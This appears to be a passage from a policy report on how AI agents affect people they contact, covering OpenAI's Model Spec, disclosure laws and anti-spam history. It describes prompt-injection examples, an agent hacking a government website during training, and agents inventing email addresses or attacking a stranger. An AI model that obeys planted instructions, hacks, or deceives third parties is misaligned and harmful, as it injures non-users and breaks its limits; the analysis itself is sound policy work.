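Someone who receives an occasional unwanted email mainly needs protection. Young's argument doesn't apply, because no developer determines how this person lives, and a consumer group can complain on behalf of all the recipients.

The case for contestation is strongest for people like Shambaugh, who suffer a rare but serious harm. No developer could have known to consult him, and defamation law would have helped him only if he could find out whom to sue.

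A debtor also needs a way to contest decisions about her own case. She might win a longer repayment plan by showing that paying £200 a month would leave her unable to afford her rent. But the lender could keep its 12-month limit for everyone else. The case for giving people a say applies to the limit itself, although a debt charity may be better placed to argue for changing it than a borrower short of time and money. Job applicants are in a similar position if most employers use the same interviewing agent. An applicant who stammers might win a second interview on appeal without changing the time limit for the next person.

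All three arguments for input apply to a guesthouse owner who depends on one company's agents. For an owner whose guests nearly all book by phone, the main remaining argument is that the developer may not know how much trouble its agents cause. A hotel chain might depend on agents as heavily as the small guesthouse does, but it can already get the developer's attention. A developer that wants to learn about the trouble should therefore seek out small owners rather than wait for comments.

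## How developers' written rules for models treat people who are not users

The guesthouse owner can't see what a traveller told an agent to do, but can read some of the rules the agent's developer wrote for it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes its Model Spec partly so that people outside the company can predict how a model will behave and point to a passage when the model surprises them.

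The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous version and finds the two similar in philosophy and in practice. But one of the changes weakens a rule that protects strangers.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a model should follow the higher one if two conflict. From the top, the levels are:

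- Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can change, even one from OpenAI.
- System: rules that OpenAI can change by adding a message to a conversation, but that developers and users can't.
- Developer: instructions from a company that builds a product on the model, such as a travel app.
- User: instructions from the person using the product.
- Guideline: defaults so weak that a hint from the user is enough to change them.

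Text that comes from anywhere else, such as a web page or an email, has no authority.

OpenAI also assigns its own rules to these levels. A user-level rule is a default that the user or developer can override with an explicit instruction. A root-level rule stays in force until OpenAI publishes a new version.

### An email from the guesthouse

Suppose an agent asks the owner about rooms in June, and the owner replies, "We're full in June. Please stop contacting me." The agent fetches the reply with an email program, so the reply enters the conversation labeled as tool output. The model takes instructions from the Model Spec and from messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user. It should ignore any instructions in tool output unless one of those sources has told it to follow them.

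Both of the owner's sentences therefore count as information, and the agent doesn't have to obey either. It can use the first to cross the guesthouse off its list and the second as evidence of what the owner wants.

The reason is security. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article about productivity without noticing that its last line is an instruction to search the user's emails for social security numbers and forward the results to a stranger. In a milder case, a guesthouse could hide a line on its website telling agents to report every other hotel in town as full.

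There is an exception for instructions that the user would want the agent to follow, which OpenAI clarified in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A coding agent, for example, should normally follow the instructions that come with its project. If the owner writes "please book through our website", the agent will probably do so, because the traveller wants a booking. The exception is less likely to cover "Stop contacting me", because following that request does nothing for the traveller.

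The security argument is much weaker for a request to stop. If an email persuades an agent to stop writing, the user usually loses only one possible room, whereas forwarding private data could ruin them. But agents shouldn't obey every request to stop. If they did, an airline could end a customer's claim for a refund by telling the customer's agent not to write again, and a landlord could do the same to a tenant who needed repairs. A developer could tell its agents to stop when asked unless the recipient owes the user an answer. Under that rule, the traveller's agent would stop writing to the guesthouse owner, who doesn't owe the traveller a reply.

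Even that rule would save the owner little time if it applied only within a single conversation. The other 59 agents that write that day wouldn't have seen the request, so the owner would have to repeat it to each one. The company behind the agents would need to keep a list of people who had asked not to hear from any of them.

### Rules that mention other people

OpenAI tells its models to consider what third parties would plausibly prefer, but only as a guide to interpreting instructions. If a traveller asks an agent to find somewhere quiet by the sea, it might infer that five enquiries are enough. The guesthouses' preferences would have little effect if she told it to write to all 40 in town, because that instruction leaves little to interpret.

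The same part of the October 2025 version forbids a model to contact people on its own initiative. If a user describes a difficult situation with a peer, the model should give advice but must never message the peer without being asked. The rule does not protect the peer from messages the user asks the model to send.

The rule on side effects is more useful to the guesthouse. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and counted sending an email as a side effect. Small changes in how agents apply such a rule could make a large difference. If one company's agents send all 60 of the owner's daily enquiries, and the company halves the number of guesthouses each agent writes to, the owner will get about 30 and save an hour and a half a day.

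OpenAI introduced this rule in September 2025 and placed it at root level. The 2026 revision moved it down to user level, so a traveller can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Users could already agree with an agent on which side effects were acceptable, but OpenAI's examples were time, money, data and access. A traveller can reasonably decide how much of her own time and money to spend on finding a room, but she has no right to decide how much of the owner's time to take up.

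The table lists the main rules that protect outsiders. The levels are those of the October 2025 version, except for side effects.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks of its models | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Consider what third parties would plausibly prefer | Root | Nobody |
| Side effects | Keep disruption to a minimum | User (root until October 2026) | Developer or user |
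| Honesty | Don't mislead third parties | User | Developer or user |
| Privacy | Don't reveal people's private information | Root | Nobody |
| Abuse | Don't gratuitously insult or harass individuals | User | Developer or user |
| Discrimination | Don't favour people for protected traits when helping users decide | Root | Nobody |
| Illicit behaviour | Don't help with it | Root | Nobody |
| Applicable law | Operate within it | System | OpenAI |

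### Honesty, abuse and consent

Under OpenAI's default rules, its models shouldn't mislead third parties. An agent booking a guesthouse room shouldn't tell the owner that a rival has quoted £85 if it has no other offer. But OpenAI defines a lie of omission as withholding something that would change the user's understanding, so the definition doesn't cover what the agent leaves out of an email to the owner. For example, the agent could ask the owner to hold a room without mentioning that it has already reserved one elsewhere.

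The traveller can also tell the agent to invent the £85 quote, because the rule is at user level. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. If the lie amounted to fraud, the root rule against helping with illicit behaviour would also apply. A bluff about a rival's price is harder to classify, and an agent that had to assume good intentions might go along with it.

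The rules protect the traveller's secrets more strongly than they protect the owner from lies. If the traveller privately tells the agent that she would pay up to £120, a root rule stops it from revealing this without her permission. That rule is sensible, because few people would let an agent bargain for them if it gave away their limit.

Letting users switch off the honesty rule in some cases is reasonable. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The user knows the figures are false, so the model isn't deceiving anyone. The rule against abuse has a similar exception, which allows a short, balding professor to ask for jokes about his height and hair.

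In both examples the user gives up their own protection, but the same instruction can also take away someone else's. The guesthouse owner hasn't agreed to hear false prices, and Scott Shambaugh didn't ask an agent to attack him. OpenAI could keep both exceptions for text that users request for their own use, and put the rules at root level when the model sends the text to someone who may rely on it or be hurt by it.

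This would cover agents that send messages themselves, but not every case. A user could ask for an insulting message, copy it and send it by hand, and the model would have no way to detect that.

### Privacy and spam

OpenAI's privacy rule is one of its strictest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants the personal details of everyone who works at a company. The model would violate the rule by guessing employees' email addresses from their names and sending test messages to see which bounced. The AI Village's agents, which run on several companies' models, have already done something similar by inventing most of the addresses for their messages to charities and journalists.

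OpenAI does want its models to provide business contact details, since a tool that couldn't find an estate agent's phone number wouldn't be much use. The guesthouse owner has published an email address to get bookings, so the privacy rule doesn't reduce the number of enquiries.

The October 2025 version has no specific rule against spam. OpenAI explained that spamming and scamming are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because they depend on how people use text after the model has written it. It relied instead on its usage policies, which it can enforce by acting against a user's account. This makes sense for a chatbot that drafts one sales letter and can't detect that its user will send it to 10,000 people, but less sense for an agent that sends all the emails itself and can therefore detect the bulk mailing.

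Suspending accounts also does nothing about the guesthouse's 60 enquiries, because none of the travellers behind them is a spammer.

### Care and social norms

The 2026 revision may help strangers more generally. It organises the Model Spec around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added a default on following social norms. Instructions often don't cover dealings with strangers, and OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

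An agent that followed existing norms wouldn't phone a restaurant at eight on a Saturday evening to ask about ingredients. But norms for people may not be enough for agents. No etiquette limits how many hotels a traveller may write to, because hardly anyone bothers to write to 40 by hand, but an agent can contact that many in seconds.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI removed references to kindness and a section telling the model to "love humanity", and thinks it was wrong to treat these as matters of style. The earlier version told models to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness. That gave an agent a reason to be considerate to the owner even when the traveller hadn't mentioned kindness. The new value of care could also give it a reason, depending on how models learn to apply it.

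The wording of these rules matters only if models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules prohibited hacking without explicit authorisation and told models to treat side effects as real even during training or tests. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent nevertheless broke into the Australian Medicare website during training and evaluation.

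### Other developers' rules

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the revision has widened this difference. A model with good character might treat a stranger well in a situation that no rule anticipated, but an owner with a complaint can more easily show that an agent broke a rule than that it was inconsiderate.

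Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability and autonomy, and requires the model to abandon a task if the only way to finish is to get around the rules. The effect on people who are not users depends on whose rules count. An agent that meets a restaurant's ban on bots must give up and tell its user if the restaurant's rules count, but may keep looking for a table if only the rules of Microsoft and its customers do. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

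Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using the company's models for spam. Like OpenAI's usage policies, it sets rules for the person giving the instructions and doesn't cover how the model should treat whoever receives the result.

### Who was consulted

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says that public criticism, feedback forms and efforts to collect democratic input have also led to many changes.

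OpenAI has run two consultations of about 1,000 people each. *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior* mentions that, for an early 2025 revision, participants in pilot studies reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules. Later that year, in an exercise called collective alignment, OpenAI asked people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It then compared their preferences with the Model Spec. OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt, and it credits the exercise with several improvements in the September 2025 version, including to the sections on safety limits and truthfulness.

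In a more ambitious experiment by Anthropic in 2023, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an AI chatbot and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on principles Anthropic had written, and was about as good at language and maths tasks. Participants therefore had a real influence on how the model behaved, though it was not a product.

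These exercises asked people what a chatbot should say to its user. None specifically recruited people whom an agent had written to or bargained with. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably have included no one in the guesthouse owner's position.

The organisers could have asked even ordinary participants to consider the other side. In a survey, people could say how many guesthouses an agent should contact when looking for a room, then answer again as if they owned one of the guesthouses. Many would probably give a lower number the second time. A developer could use the difference to judge how far its users' preferences depend on not having to answer the emails. Real owners would still be worth asking, because they know how long a reply takes.

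### Adding disclosure and loyalty

AI alignment researchers usually try to make an AI system do what its principal wants, even when the instructions are incomplete. Riedl and Desai would add two aims from agency law, loyalty and disclosure.

Loyalty means that the agent serves its principal and not the company that built it. An agent that steers travellers towards guesthouses that pay its developer a commission would be disloyal. OpenAI already prohibits some of this with a root-level rule that its models may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. However, loyalty mostly helps the traveller, and a more loyal agent might haggle harder with the guesthouse owner.

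Disclosure helps the people an agent deals with. If an agent told the owner that it was acting for somebody and, where it mattered, for whom, the owner could ask for a deposit before holding a room, or give priority to a traveller who had stayed before.

OpenAI's honesty rule only partly supports disclosure, because users can override its ban on misleading third parties and it doesn't count silence towards them as lying. To adopt Riedl and Desai's proposal, OpenAI would have to make disclosure a rule that users can't override. This needn't conflict with the traveller's privacy, because an agent can say that it is acting for someone and withhold the name until it makes a booking.

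### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They are most concerned about high-stakes uses, such as agents working for governments. A corrupt official usually needs other people's help to commit a crime, and those people may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An obedient AI agent would remove this obstacle. The researchers therefore propose that the law give AI agents duties, even if it doesn't treat them as legal persons with rights.

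OpenAI's rules give some protection to people who are not users. Its models must not help with illicit behaviour, and users can't switch off the requirement to operate within applicable law. But OpenAI forbids its models to enforce the law, for example by reporting their users. An agent might refuse to help a lender harass a debtor, but it wouldn't warn the debtor or tell a regulator.

Law-following agents would be especially useful to people who can't find out who sent an agent. Suppose a legislature limited each traveller's agent to ten enquiries per trip. The guesthouse owner could hardly trace and sue everyone who broke the limit, but a law-following agent would refuse to send an eleventh. The owner would then have some influence over how agents behave by voting, even without a seat on any company's panel.

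The proposal works best for rules as precise as that one. Whether ten calls a day to a debtor amount to harassment may depend on what the caller says and how the debtor responds, and courts can disagree. Depending on how cautious it is, an agent might refuse to make calls that a court would allow or make calls that a court would later rule against.

Agents would also have to know which country's law to follow. OpenAI says this may depend on where the developer and user are, but its examples don't include the recipient's location. If the limit on enquiries were a British law, it might do little to protect an owner in Cornwall from emails sent by the agent of a traveller in Texas.

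## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

OpenAI's default honesty rule doesn't count silence towards a third party as lying, so an agent could follow it and still email a guesthouse without mentioning that it is software. The law now requires more in some places. California's bot law took effect in July 2019, and Utah, Maine and the European Union have since adopted their own rules. Most of these rules suit a company's chatbot talking to a customer, and some don't cover an agent that a customer sends to a company.

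### Reasons for a right to know

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) argue that people who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions and judge how far to trust it. For example, the guesthouse might receive an email that reads, "We'd love to spend our anniversary with you." If a person typed it, the owner has some reason to think the couple will come, since few people would write that to 40 hotels by hand, but it is weak evidence if an agent wrote it.

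Knowing also matters for consent. A debtor might tell a human collector that she has been ill but hesitate to tell software that can store every word. If she explains her illness because she believes a person is listening, she hasn't really agreed to the conversation she is having. People also can't refuse to deal with AI agents if they can't recognise them. The booking platform Resy bans bots, for example, but the ban does little for a restaurant if a bot can pass for a diner.

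These reasons don't apply equally to every contact. EPIC, an American privacy group that supports disclosure on phone calls, accepts that many calls with AI voices only remind someone of a medical appointment. The patient would do the same thing whether a person or an AI called.

A label saying that the sender is an AI doesn't reveal who the agent is acting for, which Riedl and Desai also want agents to disclose. The guesthouse owner might care more about who wants the room than about whether an AI sent the request, and might refuse someone who wrecked a room last year even if a human secretary were booking for them.

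### California, Utah and Maine

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California online about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive the recipient about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the section.

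This law can protect a business from a private person's agent, because "any person" includes a traveller and an agent haggling over a room is trying to bring about a sale. But the law requires intent, so it doesn't cover most of the guesthouse's 60 daily enquiries. A traveller might break the law if she told her agent to pose as a nurse on a small salary to get a discount, but probably not if the agent truthfully asked for a room and signed with her name. The law also may not cover private email, because it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application. Recipients can't sue under it. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that enforcement falls to the state's Attorney General, who can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

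The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have helped the guesthouse more. It would have required anyone using a bot, including a private individual, to make sure the bot identified itself in its first message and answered truthfully if asked. The sender's intentions would no longer have mattered. A committee held the bill back in August 2025.

Maine's law doesn't require proof of intent either. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot or other computer technology to trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. The law protects only consumers, so it doesn't protect a guesthouse owner selling rooms.

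In Utah, disclosure usually depends on the other person asking. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier to admit to using AI in a consumer transaction if someone makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. This helps people who are suspicious, but someone the AI has fooled has no reason to ask. The law is stricter with licensed occupations. A therapist, for example, must disclose the AI before a written conversation starts if it will give mental health advice or collect health data. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation, so 10,000 violations could cost a company $25 million. A company can avoid the risk by disclosing the AI at the start of every conversation and throughout it.

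The Utah Code's *Definitions* describe a supplier as someone who regularly solicits, engages in or enforces consumer transactions. That could include a debt collector pursuing payment for a sofa, but not a traveller looking for a room. The company behind a booking agent might be a supplier, since brokers count, and the guesthouse owner could then argue for a right to an answer. But that argument might well fail, because Utah defines generative AI as a system designed to simulate conversation with a consumer. According to Alston & Bird, an American law firm, Utah's rule also applied to dealings between businesses until legislators narrowed it in 2025.

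In both states, the disclosure rules protect consumers but not businesses. If the owner installed a chatbot to answer enquiries, Maine would require the owner to disclose it to human travellers, and Utah would require this only if they asked. Neither state would require a traveller's agent to disclose to the owner that it is an AI. Protecting only consumers made sense when they were nearly always the weaker party, but it makes less sense when a large developer's software is bargaining with the owner of a small business.

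### The European rule for agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act six days earlier, postponed some other deadlines but not this one. The only exception gives providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content.

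The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI falls on the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. A traveller who uses an agent to arrange a holiday has no duties under the Act, but the company that offers the agent must design it to disclose that it is an AI. The European Commission says this duty applies when agents make bookings or negotiate, and that it also applies when the person they contact is acting for a business. The owner of a guesthouse in Brittany and a receptionist at a hotel chain are therefore both entitled to know. If a company can't predict whether its agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

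The provider is responsible whoever the user is, so users can't waive the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. If a traveller told her agent to pose as her sister and it obeyed, the owner would not learn that it was an AI, and the provider could face a fine. OpenAI's rules let users override the ban on misleading third parties, but in Europe the company can't let them do so to hide that an agent is an AI.

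The guidelines also say that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", as Riedl and Desai would like. This requirement is less secure, because Article 50 itself mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

Providers can choose how to word the notice, within limits. A label at the top of an email or a sentence at the start of a call would be enough, but mentioning AI in the terms and conditions, hiding a watermark in the file or calling the software an "assistant" would not. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. One is usually enough, though the Commission wants reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about financial advice or complaints. The AI must also identify itself whenever somebody asks. Read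 literally, these rules might let a company notify the guesthouse owner only once, because the same AI system sends all its travellers' enquiries. But if each agent also has to disclose a different principal, each will need to send its own notice.

Providers can skip the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. Under the Commission's interpretation, this exception would apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough that hoteliers know such agents exist.

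National authorities enforce most of this. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the EU's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the agent and the underlying model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected may complain to an authority.

The table shows how each law would treat an agent that a traveller sends to a guesthouse by email.

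| Law | Who must disclose | When | Does it cover the traveller's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone using a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | No set time, but disclosure is a defence | Only if the traveller intends to deceive, and perhaps not by email |
| Utah | Suppliers dealing with consumers, and licensed occupations | If asked, or at the start for high-risk services | Probably not |
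| Maine | Anyone trading with a consumer who might be misled | No set time | No |
| European Union | The company that provides the agent | By the first interaction | Yes |

### Phone calls with artificial voices

American rules on phone calls rely on consent, which protects people more than a label does. In February 2024 the FCC, the communications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. With some exceptions, that law forbids artificial-voice calls to residential lines unless the person called has already agreed to them, and telemarketers need that agreement in writing.

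The residential rule doesn't protect a restaurant if an agent repeatedly calls its business line to ask about ingredients. The ruling doesn't help with email either, because it doesn't require consent for AI-written text, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024). In September 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed further rules on AI-generated calls, including a requirement to disclose the AI during the call.

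### What disclosure costs

Companies have a commercial reason to dislike these rules. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

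A customer who hangs up on a chatbot is using the choice that disclosure is supposed to provide, even if a company might present the lost sale as a drawback of disclosure. Some customers may still have turned down an offer that suited them, because they thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although it did the job as competently as it did without disclosure. Disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced sales by less, but companies can't do that in Europe, where the notice has to come first.

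Prejudice against machines can also hurt both sides. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Some played with a person and others with a bot. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. Players who knew their partner was a bot didn't overcome their bias, even after many rounds in which it cooperated.

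Both experiments predate today's language models. Luo and colleagues found that customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure, so the effect may well have shrunk since.

A newer experiment suggests that disclosure sometimes has no effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. Labels may therefore do little to protect recipients from manipulation. But reading a policy argument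 is quite different from hearing a sales call, where a person who is persuaded may spend money.

None of these experiments put the participants in the position of a guesthouse owner. A researcher could do this by sending the same enquiry to several hundred guesthouses, labelling half the emails as coming from an AI, and counting the replies. The owners would spend time answering fake enquiries, which is a good reason to ask for volunteers.

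### Anonymous senders and synthetic voices

Disclosure laws may also conflict with the right to speak anonymously, which the US Supreme Court protected in 1995 when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Lamo and Calo (2019) warn in *Regulating Bot Speech* that enforcing a bot law can threaten that right, because people accused of being bots may have to reveal who they are to prove they are human.

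The danger to anonymity is greatest on social networks, where strangers often accuse each other of being bots. It is smaller for an agent that labels its own emails, since "I am an AI" does not identify anyone. But the Commission's second requirement, that an agent disclose whom it is acting for, could. For example, a tenant using an agent to ask the council whether her landlord has a licence would have good reason to withhold her name.

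Disclosure can mislead as well. Someone who can't speak may phone a restaurant and type her words for a synthetic voice to read out. If the call begins with "This is an AI", the restaurant may hang up on her. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reports that the American consent rules apply even when a live person controls the artificial voice. The FCC's later proposal aimed partly to let people with disabilities use AI on the phone. A longer but more accurate notice would be "I am typing, and a computer is reading this out."

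### When a person edits the agent's draft

Many messages are written partly by a person and partly by AI. The California Legislature's *SB 1001* defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. The account of a traveller who rewrote half of every AI-drafted email would fall outside that definition. It is less clear whether the definition would cover her account if she only changed "Dear Sir" to "Hello".

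Under the Commission's test, no notice is necessary if a human has properly reviewed the message and sent it as the main person in the conversation. It isn't enough that a human could step in. The test is sensible, but recipients can't tell whether an email meets it. If an agent drafts 40 enquiries and the traveller taps "send" on each after a glance, she may believe that she has reviewed them. Either way, the guesthouse owner gets the same email and spends three minutes on it.

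People also have a reason to keep quiet about such help. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for a task were consistently trusted less than those who didn't. Those exposed by somebody else lost even more trust. A traveller who tells a guesthouse that an agent wrote their email may therefore get a cooler reply than one who conceals it, unless the concealment is likely to be discovered, which it usually isn't with a single email.

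### What a label leaves out

In September 2026, agents on the iLands platform annoyed academics and journalists with sales pitches, but they generally met the most basic demand of these laws by saying that they were AIs. *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email to Kgomo from one of these agents, which called itself "an AI to be straight with you" and offered a memo on how to market his publishing software. It added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo found the criticism of his product specific enough to keep reading, but he still didn't know who had authorised the email or who would answer for it.

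Kgomo treats a message's relevance as separate from whether the recipient invited it and whether the sender will respect a refusal. Labelling the message as AI-written doesn't settle any of these questions. He also worries that better messages make the burden worse, because he can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but a plausible criticism of his own work takes time to assess. He suggests that an agent should have to show whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach somebody who can stop it. A recipient who wants the emails to end would find a way to reach that person more useful than a label.

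A label lets the guesthouse owner refuse enquiries from AI agents, but refusing could be expensive. Deleting all 60 enquiries at five seconds each would take five minutes a day instead of the three hours spent answering them. But if two of them would have led to bookings worth £300 each, the owner would lose £600 a day by deleting them, and would probably go on answering.

The owner would benefit more from knowing how many other guesthouses had received the same enquiry. If an agent writes to 40 guesthouses and books one, and each reply takes three minutes, the average guesthouse spends two hours on replies for every booking it wins. If the agent writes to four, it spends 12 minutes. An owner who knew this number could answer the second agent and ignore the first, which would give travellers a reason to write to fewer places. None of these laws requires agents to disclose this number.

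Deciding what agents must disclose is part of deciding how they should behave, and hoteliers could have had some influence over it. The Commission consulted the public on a draft of its guidelines, so an association of small hotels could have raised the owner's actual problem by asking for the number of recipients to appear beside the AI label. Travel companies would probably have objected that this weakens their customers' position, since an owner who knows that 39 rivals have the same email may not bother to offer a discount.

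Under current law, the owner can complain to an authority about an enquiry that hides the fact that it came from an AI. If all 60 enquiries are labelled as coming from an AI, the owner has no grounds for complaint under Article 50.

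## How email recipients came to set rules for automated senders

A guesthouse owner can refuse messages from AI agents without waiting for a new law. Email server operators have refused mail from spammers since the 1990s, and companies that send bulk email must now meet requirements set by Google and other mailbox providers. Email is a natural precedent for AI agents because no other automated senders have faced so much organised resistance from the people they contact.

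### Usenet and early email

Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* describes an invitation that the computer maker DEC sent in 1978 to every West Coast address on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. DEC was rebuked for breaking the network's rules on appropriate use. A rebuke can work on a small network whose members care what others think of them.

In April 1994, Canter and Siegel, two Phoenix lawyers, used a script to advertise their services for the US green card lottery in every discussion group on Usenet, a conferencing system with several thousand groups. Angry users flooded the lawyers' phone lines and mailboxes and overloaded their internet provider, which hurt many uninvolved people. The backlash didn't deter the lawyers, who were proud of what they had done and wrote a book teaching others to do it.

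Volunteers eventually brought Usenet spam under control with cancel messages, which tell servers to delete a post. Cancelling other people's posts had been a serious breach of etiquette. An early attempt to automate it had gone wrong in March 1993, when a bug made Richard Depew's software post 200 messages in a row. As far as Templeton can tell, these were the first Usenet posts that anyone called spam.

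To avoid becoming censors, the volunteers ignored a post's content and counted how often it appeared. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) defines the measure they used, the Breidbart Index, as the sum of the square roots of the number of groups each copy of a message went to. Volunteers could cancel the posts if the index reached 20 within 45 days. Twenty copies posted to one group each would reach the limit, and so would four copies posted to 25 groups each, since 4 × √25 = 20. The square root made one copy sent to several groups at once count for less than separate copies sent to each, because someone who read all those groups would see the single copy only once.

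Slightly customised copies counted as the same message, and so did posts advertising the same service. By this measure, an agent that wrote separately to 40 guesthouses about the same holiday would score 40, twice the limit. Anyone could count posts on Usenet, but each guesthouse owner sees only one of the 40 emails.

### How a blocklist works

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. At first, networks that used the list refused all traffic from those addresses. In *History Question*, Vixie (2008) recalls that Eric Ziegast, who worked for him, thought refusing only email would be enough. In October 1997 Ziegast put the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to look up internet names, so any email server could consult it. The list became the best-known product of the Mail Abuse Prevention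 System (MAPS).

*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) explains how a lookup works. Suppose a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver an email to a server that uses the blocklist bad.example.com.

1. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It looks up that name in the DNS.
3. If the address is on the blocklist, the server gets back a code, usually 127.0.0.2, and often a short explanation. If it isn't, the server finds no entry.
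4. The server refuses the connection if it finds an entry, or counts the entry as one piece of evidence in an overall spam score.

Levine warns that anyone who uses a blocklist is trusting the people who run it to manage part of their server. Some operators who wanted to close a blocklist have listed every address in the world, so that any server still using it would treat all incoming mail as spam.

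### Disputes over wrongful listing

Blocklist operators were willing to block even very large companies. Vixie (1998), in *RBL Update*, reports blocking Microsoft a second time, for three and a half days, because spam was passing through its mail servers. Microsoft at first responded by moving the servers to different addresses. Such a block could also stop mail from customers who had never sent spam.

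Some senders sued MAPS, which had published a page called "How to Sue Us", hoping to establish its right to publish a blocklist. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, MAPS faced three lawsuits in 2000, including one from the polling company Harris Interactive. Vixie later wrote in *Global Blackhole Service* that he regretted being unable to keep the service noncommercial, because "lawyers are expensive, and volunteers burn out faster than employees".

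Spamhaus, which publishes free and commercial blocklists, was in a similar dispute. In *e360 Insight v. Spamhaus*, an email marketing company won $11.7 million in 2006 after Spamhaus, then based in Britain, stopped defending the case in an American court. In 2011 an appeals court cut the award to $3 because the company hadn't proved its losses. Spamhaus had in effect won, but the litigation took five years, which few small senders could afford.

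Operators could also have conflicts of interest. The network AboveNet blocked ORBS, another anti-spam project, which was scanning the internet for mail servers that spammers could exploit. Two AboveNet executives were also owners of MAPS. Vixie maintains that ORBS had broken AboveNet's terms of use and that the dispute got so much attention only because of the link to MAPS. He may be right, but there was no neutral body to settle the dispute.

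### Opt-out and consent laws

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send commercial email without asking first, but they must let people opt out and must stop within ten business days of a request. Canada's anti-spam law, most of which took effect in 2014, and the European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally require the recipient's consent beforehand, with exceptions for some existing customers.

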